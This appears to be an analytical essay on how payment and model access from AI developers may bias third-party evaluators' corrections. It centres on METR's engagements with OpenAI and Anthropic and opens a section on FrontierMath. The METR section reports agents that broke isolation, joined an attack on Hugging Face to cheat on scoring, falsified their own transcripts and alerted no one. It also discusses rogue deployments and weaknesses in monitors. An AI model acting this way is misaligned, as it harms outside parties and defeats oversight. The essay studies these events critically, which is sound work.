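# When AI developers pay their evaluators: who gets to contest, delay or reword the findings

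## What a correction channel is and how payment can tilt it

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by people outside the companies that build them. A model's developer is the company that trains and releases it; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The evaluator may be a nonprofit, a university group, a government institute or a commercial firm. Its finding can be a test score, a place in a ranking, or a written judgement about whether a model is dangerous. Developers care about the finding because it puts them above or below their competitors. Users and the public care because they have little else to go on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes scores as stand-ins for abilities that buyers cannot assess directly. Regulators are little better informed, since they also rely on published scores, incident reports and press coverage.

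A correction channel is any route by which someone can get an evaluator's finding changed, delayed or reworded, before or after publication. Many evaluators receive support from the developers they test, such as fees, computing credits or early access to models. The usual worry is that this support leads evaluators to write more favorable reports. A narrower worry, which is easier to investigate, is that when a developer objects to a finding, its support gets it a better hearing than its rivals, users or critics would get.

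### Why evaluators need a correction channel

Evaluators would be wrong to shut out this kind of influence by ignoring everything developers tell them, because tests of AI models contain many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its very hard mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Other benchmarks have errors too. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched nine widely used benchmarks for questions on which the models' answers formed a statistically odd pattern, then had experts review them. Up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

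Grading software can also contain errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a test in which AI agents handle airline customer service. A general-purpose agent trailed a purpose-built one by 13 points on tasks that use the airline's database. But the general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so about half of its attempts were recorded as failures without being graded. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed. Liu used only published files, and the maintainers of one of the two leaderboards confirmed three errors within five weeks. Outsiders can therefore get errors acknowledged, at least when the evaluator publishes enough for them to find the mistakes.

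Often only the developer can find an evaluator's mistake. It knows which version of the model the evaluator tested, with what settings and safeguards, and whether a different set-up would have done better. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces an early example of this gap in understanding, a caveat that nobody could reliably judge the risks of OpenAI's GPT-4 until the evaluators had tested the final version and done their own fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives narrowing the gap as a reason for letting evaluators in. A developer's complaint that an evaluator got something wrong therefore deserves attention, and a good evaluator will sometimes accept the correction.

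### Contesting, delaying and rewording

To contest a finding is to argue that it is wrong and ask for a different one. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores ten developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The developers received their draft scores, and eight of them contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points.

Delaying a finding means holding back its publication, whether or not anyone disputes it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a developer, warns that the developer's notification and review procedures could hold up disclosures.

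Rewording a finding leaves its conclusion in place but changes what readers learn about it, through softer phrasing or deletion. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), information that readers need to judge a model's risk can also be information the developer considers a trade secret, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Contesting, delaying and rewording findings leave different evidence. A developer that contests a score has to supply a reason, which a third party can check. It can delay a report without giving a reason, and the delay can help it as much as a better score if the report appears after customers have chosen. Rewording is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because readers see only the final text.

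Each also has an honest use, such as keeping attack instructions or a competitor's training methods out of a published report. But the same contract clause can serve both honest and dishonest uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised something similar days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations then told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication, out of concern for trade secrets. These unnamed sources described bargaining positions, and their account doesn't establish that either company got a finding changed.

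### Who is heard, and which errors the evaluator fixes

Correction can be unequal in two ways that are easily confused. The evaluator can listen to some people more than others, or it can remove more of the errors that hurt a developer than of the errors that help it.

The Transparency Index shows how a correction channel can become one-sided without any bad faith. Its team sent each company its own draft scores, with the source and justification for each, and in most cases rejected the company's objections. But no company has a reason to report that its own score is too high. A rival might have done so, but rivals did not receive the draft. When only the company being scored can object, the evaluator will hear only about scores that seem too low.

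The choice of which tasks to audit can tilt the findings in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct code because it differs in some detail that wasn't specified in the task description, or that check for features missing from the description. Those are real errors, and they all lower scores. A task with tests so lax that they pass broken code would be among those o3 consistently solved, which the audit left out.

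It would be unfair to call this self-serving, because OpenAI also reported that its own models and its competitors' had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores, and it stopped publishing its results on the benchmark. A later audit of a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, was broader. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and engineers judged 249 of those broken. For 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lax. Errors can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and people find the ones that raise scores when they look for them.

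An unfavourable error is one the developer would like removed, and it need not be one that makes the model look dangerous. *The AI Eval Political Economy* points out that alarming results can suit a developer, because a frightening ability still shows that the model is capable, which is good publicity for a company that wants to look close to a breakthrough.

### What could buy a hearing

Fees are the simplest form of support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Developers can also give evaluators computing credits, which cover costs the evaluators would otherwise have to pay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, has said on its website that AI companies gave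 it such credits for its research (*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*).

A developer can also own the test. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

An evaluator that owns shares in a developer profits when the developer does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. A developer can also invest in an evaluator. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions Meta's acquisition deal for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to developers and also ranks their models.

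Developers may also buy other services from their evaluator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* notes that OpenAI and Cohere were Scale AI's customers while it ranked their models, and simulates how such a double role might affect an evaluator's judgments. Two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the expert staff of two data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, the researchers trained one model on each set of answers, and each chatbot then judged both models' replies to 805 queries. GPT-4o narrowly preferred the model trained on its own answers, 407 to 396, while Claude preferred its own by 489 to 314. Results from two chatbots are weak evidence of how a real company's staff would behave. The simulation also included no complaints or corrections, which suggests that a customer relationship could shift a score before anyone objects. A clean correction record would therefore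 not be enough to show that an evaluator is unbiased.

Finally, developers can give evaluators access to unreleased models. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before release) since GPT-4.

### Why access can work like payment

Access to a model can work like payment, even though no money moves and the evaluator needs it to do the job, because it is valuable and the developer can withdraw it. An evaluator that suspects a harsh report will lose it access to the next model weighs much the same risk as one that suspects it will lose the next fee. That suspicion can have an effect even if the developer never makes a threat.

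*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier research, says that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the company declined to submit its latest model to a British government-backed institute and promised wide-ranging access to a different one. The account shows that the choice was Anthropic's, though nothing in it suggests that the company was punishing an unwelcome finding. Developers also decide how much access to give. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged.

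*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. In one respect this is worse than depending on a fee, because a foundation or a government can replace a developer's money, but only the developer can provide its unreleased model. An evaluator that refuses every payment may therefore be as dependent on developers as one that charges them. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate, but operational independence looks much harder to achieve.

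Concern for reputation counteracts the pressure to please a paying developer. An evaluator's work loses most of its value if readers think it goes easy on developers, and a developer that drops a respected critic invites questions about why. Which pressure is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a famous nonprofit and a small firm with one large client.

### A worked example

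Suppose two developers have equally good models, and an evaluator scores each model with an error of 5 points, upward or downward with equal probability. Developer A pays the evaluator. The evaluator fixes 80% of the errors that hurt A, because A looks for them and gets a prompt answer when it reports them. It fixes 10% of the errors that help A, which the evaluator's own staff happen to notice. Developer B pays nothing, and the evaluator fixes 10% of the errors in B's scores, whether they help or hurt B.

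Half the time, A starts with an error of −5. It survives in 20% of those cases, so the average error left over is −1. The other half of the time A starts with +5, which survives in 90% of cases and leaves an average of +4.5. Putting the halves together:

A: ½ × (−1) + ½ × (+4.5) = +1.75 points

B: ½ × (−4.5) + ½ × (+4.5) = 0 points

More generally, if the error has size *e*, and the evaluator fixes a share *u* of unfavourable errors and a share *f* of favourable ones, the average bias is *e*(*u* − *f*)/2. Only the gap between the two shares matters. An evaluator could fix nearly everything or nearly nothing and stay unbiased, provided it did so evenly. Changing who gets which treatment separates the two inequalities:

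| Share of errors the evaluator fixes | A's average bias | B's average bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% in both directions; B: 10% in both | 0 | 0 | A's score is more accurate, but neither gains on average |
| A and B: 80% of unfavourable, 10% of favourable | +1.75 | +1.75 | Both scores are too high; neither developer gains on the other |
| A: 80% of unfavourable, 10% of favourable; B: 10% of both | +1.75 | 0 | The comparison favours A |

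The percentages are illustrative. Nobody in the third row has done anything improper. Every complaint A made was right, and every correction replaced a wrong score with a true one. A's published score is exactly correct 45% of the time, compared with 10% for B's. Yet if the two models' errors are independent, A scores higher than B in 45% of comparisons and lower in about 26%, even though the models are equally good. Without corrections, each would have scored higher a quarter of the time.

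The corrections even make the gap between the two scores less noisy on average. But random errors tend to cancel over many tests, and a lean of 1.75 points does not. A reviewer who examined A's complaints one by one would approve them all and miss the problem, which lies in the corrections that nobody requested. (A developer can get a similar lift without correcting anything, by running many tests and publishing the best result.)

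### What would count as evidence

Contract terms are the easiest evidence to interpret. An approval right lets the developer veto publication of a report, while a courtesy draft lets it comment and try to persuade the evaluator to make changes, but not block the report. METR's terms have included both. But a contract only establishes what a developer may do. A developer might never use its veto, or might get its way informally without having one.

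Records of changes are more direct evidence of the behaviour. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can see what changed and consider whether the changes favoured the company. As in the worked example, though, a log of corrections omits errors that nobody raised. To estimate what is missing, someone would have to re-check a random sample of findings, including those favourable to the company.

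Researchers can also compare developers that pay with developers that don't, as they have in credit rating, where the rated company usually pays for its own rating. But payers differ from non-payers in other ways. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the Index team scored considerably higher, partly because companies that engage disclose more, which earns points. A company with a large staff for dealing with evaluators may win more corrections than its rivals whether or not it pays, and researchers who simply compared the two groups would attribute the difference to payment.

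An experiment that varies who pays would avoid this problem. Evaluators could test the same models with the same access, but be randomly assigned to receive their fee from the developer or from a common fund. Researchers would then compare the share of unfavourable errors that evaluators fix with the share of favourable errors they fix. Holding access constant matters because evaluators paid from a common fund would still depend on developers if developers could choose them. A second version could leave the fees unchanged and guarantee some evaluators access to the next few models whatever they publish. If those evaluators became more willing to reject a developer's objections, some of the influence that people attribute to money would come from control over access.

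## METR: from approval by the developer to notice of publication

METR's history comes fairly close to separating the influence of money from the influence of access, which no experiment has yet done. METR tests the most advanced AI models for abilities that could make them dangerous, mainly the ability to carry out long tasks without human supervision. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and became a separate nonprofit under its current name in December 2023. METR takes no fees from the developers it assesses, so if it still listens to them more than to their rivals or critics, fees can't be the reason.

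### Fees refused, credits accepted

METR states on its website that it accepts no compensation for its assessments. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free tokens (the units of text used to measure model use). Its money comes from other sources, and its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, records that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

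Credits are a payment in kind, so METR isn't a perfect example of an unpaid evaluator, though the credits are small beside its other income. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits to investigate a hacking incident that summer. That is a little over half a percent of the $71 million, and METR could presumably have paid it itself. But it could hardly have bought the access that came with the credits. OpenAI gave METR a version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block requests about hacking, raised its usage limit tenfold, and showed it the private reasoning of more than a thousand AI agents.

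METR also labels each of the fifteen model evaluations on its website according to whether the developer took part. Twelve were partnerships, all with American companies. The other three were done without company involvement and cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without permission. Those developers presumably had no chance to comment on a draft, whereas OpenAI had that chance and more. So METR's partners can seek corrections in a way some of their rivals can't, because they control access to their models. It is harder to establish whether they have used this to change any findings. Most of the evidence comes from METR itself, which has been unusually open about its contracts and editing.

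### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. In October it published a review of the safety tests on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. OpenAI had the right to approve both documents.

Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was removed from the GPT-5 report: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a document METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

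METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 weren't misleading. OpenAI had therefore supplied part of the evidence for a reassuring finding, and then removed part of the description of that evidence. It may have had good commercial reasons, and nothing suggests that the missing details were unfavourable. But a critic would have needed them to argue that METR had been too easily reassured.

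The gpt-oss review had a narrower purpose. Once a developer releases a model for download, other people can retrain it, including people who want help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI had tried such retraining itself to see whether the model would cross a danger threshold the company calls "High". It asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method, and told them to suggest only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight.

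METR considered six of its recommendations urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five. The sixth was to set clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but didn't share them. METR included this complaint in its review, which OpenAI approved, so an approval right evidently doesn't stop an evaluator from criticising a developer.

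OpenAI did, however, get that passage changed. In discussing how the company had responded on the criteria, METR had originally pointed out differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR described this as its one material edit and said its conclusions had not changed. The confidentiality rule is ordinary, but the deletion concerned the only urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met, and readers can't tell whether the comparison would have made the company look worse.

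OpenAI also had to approve the text in which METR describes what OpenAI removed. METR deserves credit for including the description, but outsiders cannot confirm that it is complete.

### When the developer writes the report

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic assessed the risks of its own models. An outside reviewer needs to know what the company has kept from the public, and Anthropic has shown METR at least some of it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. The evidence listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version of an earlier report.

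That updated review is one of the two documents METR published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported it.

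Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, and METR wrote the updated review to cover the expected changes. METR advised readers to rely on the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it. The criticism stayed on record after Anthropic had started to fix the problem, whereas readers of the gpt-oss review can't see what OpenAI's comments changed.

METR didn't lose its access over the criticism either. According to METR's *Updates*, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release that September, and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. This is only one case, and METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so the company had less to resent. A finding that the model was dangerous would be a harder test.

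### Notice instead of approval

In February 2026 METR began a larger exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

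None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. METR sent them a courtesy draft one week before planned publication and told them this was a notice, not a request for approval. After they commented, it made minor edits to fix inaccuracies or add information. Formally, this is a large change from the 2025 OpenAI contracts.

The companies still had considerable control over what METR published. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. The company could redact that information or have METR present it anonymously. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note in the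 text.

Each company could also withdraw without the public being told, at any time until it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed to the end. There is no evidence that any company left, but readers would not have known if a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn. Because the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, the report may not represent the industry as a whole.

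METR also wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the offer of a silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. It said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment, and had tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. METR said that it still stood by its conclusions, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

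METR said the claims it left out were unflattering, and it gave its relationships with companies as the context for leaving them out. It didn't report cutting weak flattering claims for the same reason. If it was stricter with unflattering claims, the report leans a little towards the companies, even though each omission is defensible because any careful editor would cut a weak claim that has little to do with the argument. A log of corrections wouldn't show this, because METR made the cuts before anybody complained.

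A little algebra shows why refusing fees doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an unflattering claim is worth *v* to readers. METR expects that publishing it would raise by *d* the chance that the developer withholds its next model, and it values access to that model at *A*. The expected cost of publishing is *d* × *A*, so METR gains by publishing only if

*v* > *d* × *A*.

A flattering claim doesn't put METR's access at risk, so METR can publish it whenever *v* is above zero. The published findings would tilt in the developer's favor because METR would hold back unflattering claims whose value lies between zero and *d* × *A*. If the developer also paid a fee *F*, which it would withdraw along with the access, the threshold for publishing an unflattering claim would rise to *d* × (*A* + *F*). Refusing the fee brings the threshold back to *d* × *A*, which is still above zero.

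This also suggests that minor criticisms and comparisons between companies are the findings at risk of disappearing, though a customer choosing between two developers might have wanted them. A major finding has a high *v* and should survive, as METR's conclusion about rogue deployments did.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The next engagement concerned an actual accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how the exercises were scored, so they could cheat.

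OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They describe the arrangement in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and gave reasons for both dates. METR could not check whether June 26 was when a model first gained administrator access to the system where the agents met. July 13 was easier to confirm because Hugging Face had reported cutting off the attackers that day.

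The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in a post published the day before the agreement. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a sensible question, but its answer could move some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test. METR's answer was broadly yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

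The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier post: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation. These limits came before any draft existed, and a developer that can exclude topics at that stage doesn't need to contest findings about them later.

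Within the agreed scope, OpenAI shared more material as the work went on. METR started with about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) that OpenAI had selected, then asked for more and received about 200. In its first draft, METR warned that it couldn't draw confident conclusions from this material. On August 3 it proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if the report explained what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full set would take too long to assemble.

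METR then checked how much it was missing by trying to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. It succeeded for only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search that METR could inspect. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them.

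The correction channel worked as it should here. METR's draft included the unfavourable statement that OpenAI had supplied too little data, and OpenAI got it changed by supplying the data. The new data was unflattering to the company, since it allowed METR to discover that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another.

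### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. Since almost everything METR learned at OpenAI was non-public, this right to redact was closer to a right of approval than the term suggests. METR's main protection was a statement at the top of the report, where it could disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything important without acknowledgement. In the published statement, METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the text notes.

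The largest visible restriction was on quoting the agents' reasoning. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of it in a private report to OpenAI, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version, citing the need to protect its intellectual property. METR chose the 30 and paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases. This is a loss in a report about motives, because a reader who doubts METR's interpretation of a paraphrased passage can't check the original words.

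Some redactions affect numbers. METR estimated how much of the agents' activity was lost when their computing environments reset to an earlier state. One calculation gave 7.5%, but METR thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure. A separate check supports the lower figure, so it's probably right. But it also makes the evidence look more complete, and readers have to take the adjustment on trust.

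OpenAI's comments covered more than redactions. METR wrote that it had made corrections in response to them, as well as edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". According to its timeline, OpenAI commented on August 2, 12, 20 and 24, and METR published on August 26. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had received one draft, a week in advance, while OpenAI commented four times over more than three weeks, though METR spent much of that time analysing new data.

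METR has not published the earlier drafts, so outsiders cannot tell factual corrections from changes in tone, or see whether an awkward fact was moved from the opening summary to a footnote.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking label. METR caught this error but warned that its anecdotes might still be too charitable to the agents. Such errors favoured OpenAI without the company having to request any change, and it had little reason to look for them when it commented on the drafts.

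OpenAI saw METR's draft before publication, but METR did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which was published the same day. OpenAI's report acknowledges that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its analysis. METR had no mandate to check the report's claims and could not have warned anyone beforehand if OpenAI had misdescribed its findings. Fortune covered both reports that afternoon in a single article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

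### Hugging Face had no recorded chance to comment

Hugging Face was the injured party, and it had information that OpenAI lacked. METR's timeline shows that every draft went to OpenAI and every round of comments came from OpenAI. It lists no drafts sent to Hugging Face and no comments from it. METR and Hugging Face may have talked informally, but there is no record that Hugging Face had a right to see the text or ask for changes.

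Hugging Face published its own technical timeline of the intrusion, which METR used to confirm when the attack ended. Publishing a timeline is not the same as checking a draft for mistakes, though. For example, METR wrote that agents had tried to create accounts on Hugging Face, and added OpenAI's statement that it had not observed them succeeding. Hugging Face runs the website where those accounts would exist, so it was the obvious organisation to ask, but OpenAI's statement is the only answer METR gives at that point.

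Confidentiality might explain some of this. METR was working with OpenAI's secrets, and OpenAI would have been reluctant to let Hugging Face, another AI company, read an unredacted draft. But METR could have sent only the passages about Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, could ask for changes of emphasis four times, while there is no record that Hugging Face had an opportunity to ask for any such changes.

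### Critics of the terms, and METR's reply

US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in September to complain that the company had restricted the audit. Citing the New York Times, he said that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. METR gives a slightly different account, in which the official period covered 18 days but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and why they hadn't received complete logs of the operation.

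He also gave an example of what a narrow scope can miss. After METR published, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. METR had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Its report could be accurate about the main message board during one week in July and still lead readers to underestimate the problem.

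Other critics argued against calling the report independent. OpenAI chose the dates, provided the data, could remove non-public information, and supplied the model that did most of the analysis. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the agents; OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. OpenAI could also decline to invite METR next time. On this view, the company got the good publicity of an outside investigation without giving up much control. A reader had made the same point about voluntary evaluation in general, writing that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation" in a comment on METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report*.

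METR had anticipated much of this in a footnote to the report. It wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies and had been aware that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. These considerations had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. METR still stood by its substantive claims on the questions in scope, and said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had set a strong precedent.

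The argument about discouraging companies has some force. METR says it was there by invitation, and without it the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's versions, with no outside reading of the transcripts. Much of what the critics know about the restrictions also comes from METR, which insisted at the outset on being able to describe them. The published findings are also unflattering, including that hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as out of bounds and that none of them alerted a human.

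But METR's argument could justify almost any concession, since a stricter evaluator will always be less welcome. It also shows that METR depends on developers for access. METR has $71 million in commitments and received no fee from OpenAI, yet it says that concern about future access affected how it edited a report on the company. That is good evidence that access can influence an evaluator without payment. METR admits to influence on drafting, tone and redactions, and nobody has shown that it affected the conclusions, so the admission isn't evidence that METR got anything important wrong. The narrow scope probably limited what the public learned more than all of the editing did.

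### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's first account, that the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

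The three published a letter on October 8 denying misconduct. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of something unrelated to METR, accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believed that the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

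CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

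It is unclear from the public record who is right. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, he may have broken a reasonable rule about what to share, or OpenAI may have punished him for being too helpful to an evaluator. Nothing indicates that METR's findings prompted the dismissals, and METR did not immediately lose its role as an evaluator. On October 22, after the dismissals, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several. The work itself may have finished before the dismissals.

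In their letter, the three said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The company reached agreements with four outside assessors the following month, so it did not abandon external evaluation.

OpenAI staff may become more guarded with METR after seeing its main contact escorted from the building. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers during its investigation and relied on them to explain how the company had put the data together. A contract can guarantee such interviews, but it can't make employees volunteer awkward facts. If they hold back, METR will learn less from the same formal access and may never know what it missed. The three researchers said that staff were already becoming more guarded. OpenAI disputes their version of events, and no outsider has measured the effect.

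### The terms compared

The table covers the four engagements in which METR reported on developers' models, tests or incidents. METR's accounts of the August 2026 investigation describe a redaction right but no separate approval right.

| Engagement | Approval | Redaction | Scope | Exit | Notice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve publication | Checklist details, reasoning extracts and context on an interim report removed | Risk of catastrophic loss of control | No silent exit known | Draft submitted for approval | No fee; free access and tokens under METR's general policy |
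| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve publication | Reference to a confidential draft removed | OpenAI's retraining tests; changes feasible in 14 business days | No silent exit known | Draft submitted for approval | No fee, under METR's general policy |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | None | Each company could redact or anonymise its non-public information | Rogue deployments by internal agents at four companies | Silent exit until a company approved use of its information | Courtesy draft one week ahead | No fee; free access to internal models |
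| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | None described | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms; thirty raw reasoning excerpts allowed | Dates set by OpenAI; seven agreed questions | No silent exit known | Four rounds of comments by OpenAI; none recorded by Hugging Face | No fee; about $400,000 in credits |

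## FrontierMath: a benchmark owned by one of the companies it ranks

Epoch AI, the nonprofit that runs FrontierMath, accepts fees from the developers it tests, which METR refuses to do. OpenAI, one of Epoch's clients, owns most of the questions, so it can study the test in a way that Anthropic, Google and its other rivals can't. This case is easier to judge than METR's reports because a mathematical answer is right or wrong no matter who disputes it.

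### What OpenAI bought

FrontierMath contains several hundred original problems, and Epoch AI has published only twelve of them. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Each correct answer earns one point, with no credit for reasoning, so a model that solves a problem correctly gets nothing if the reference answer is wrong.

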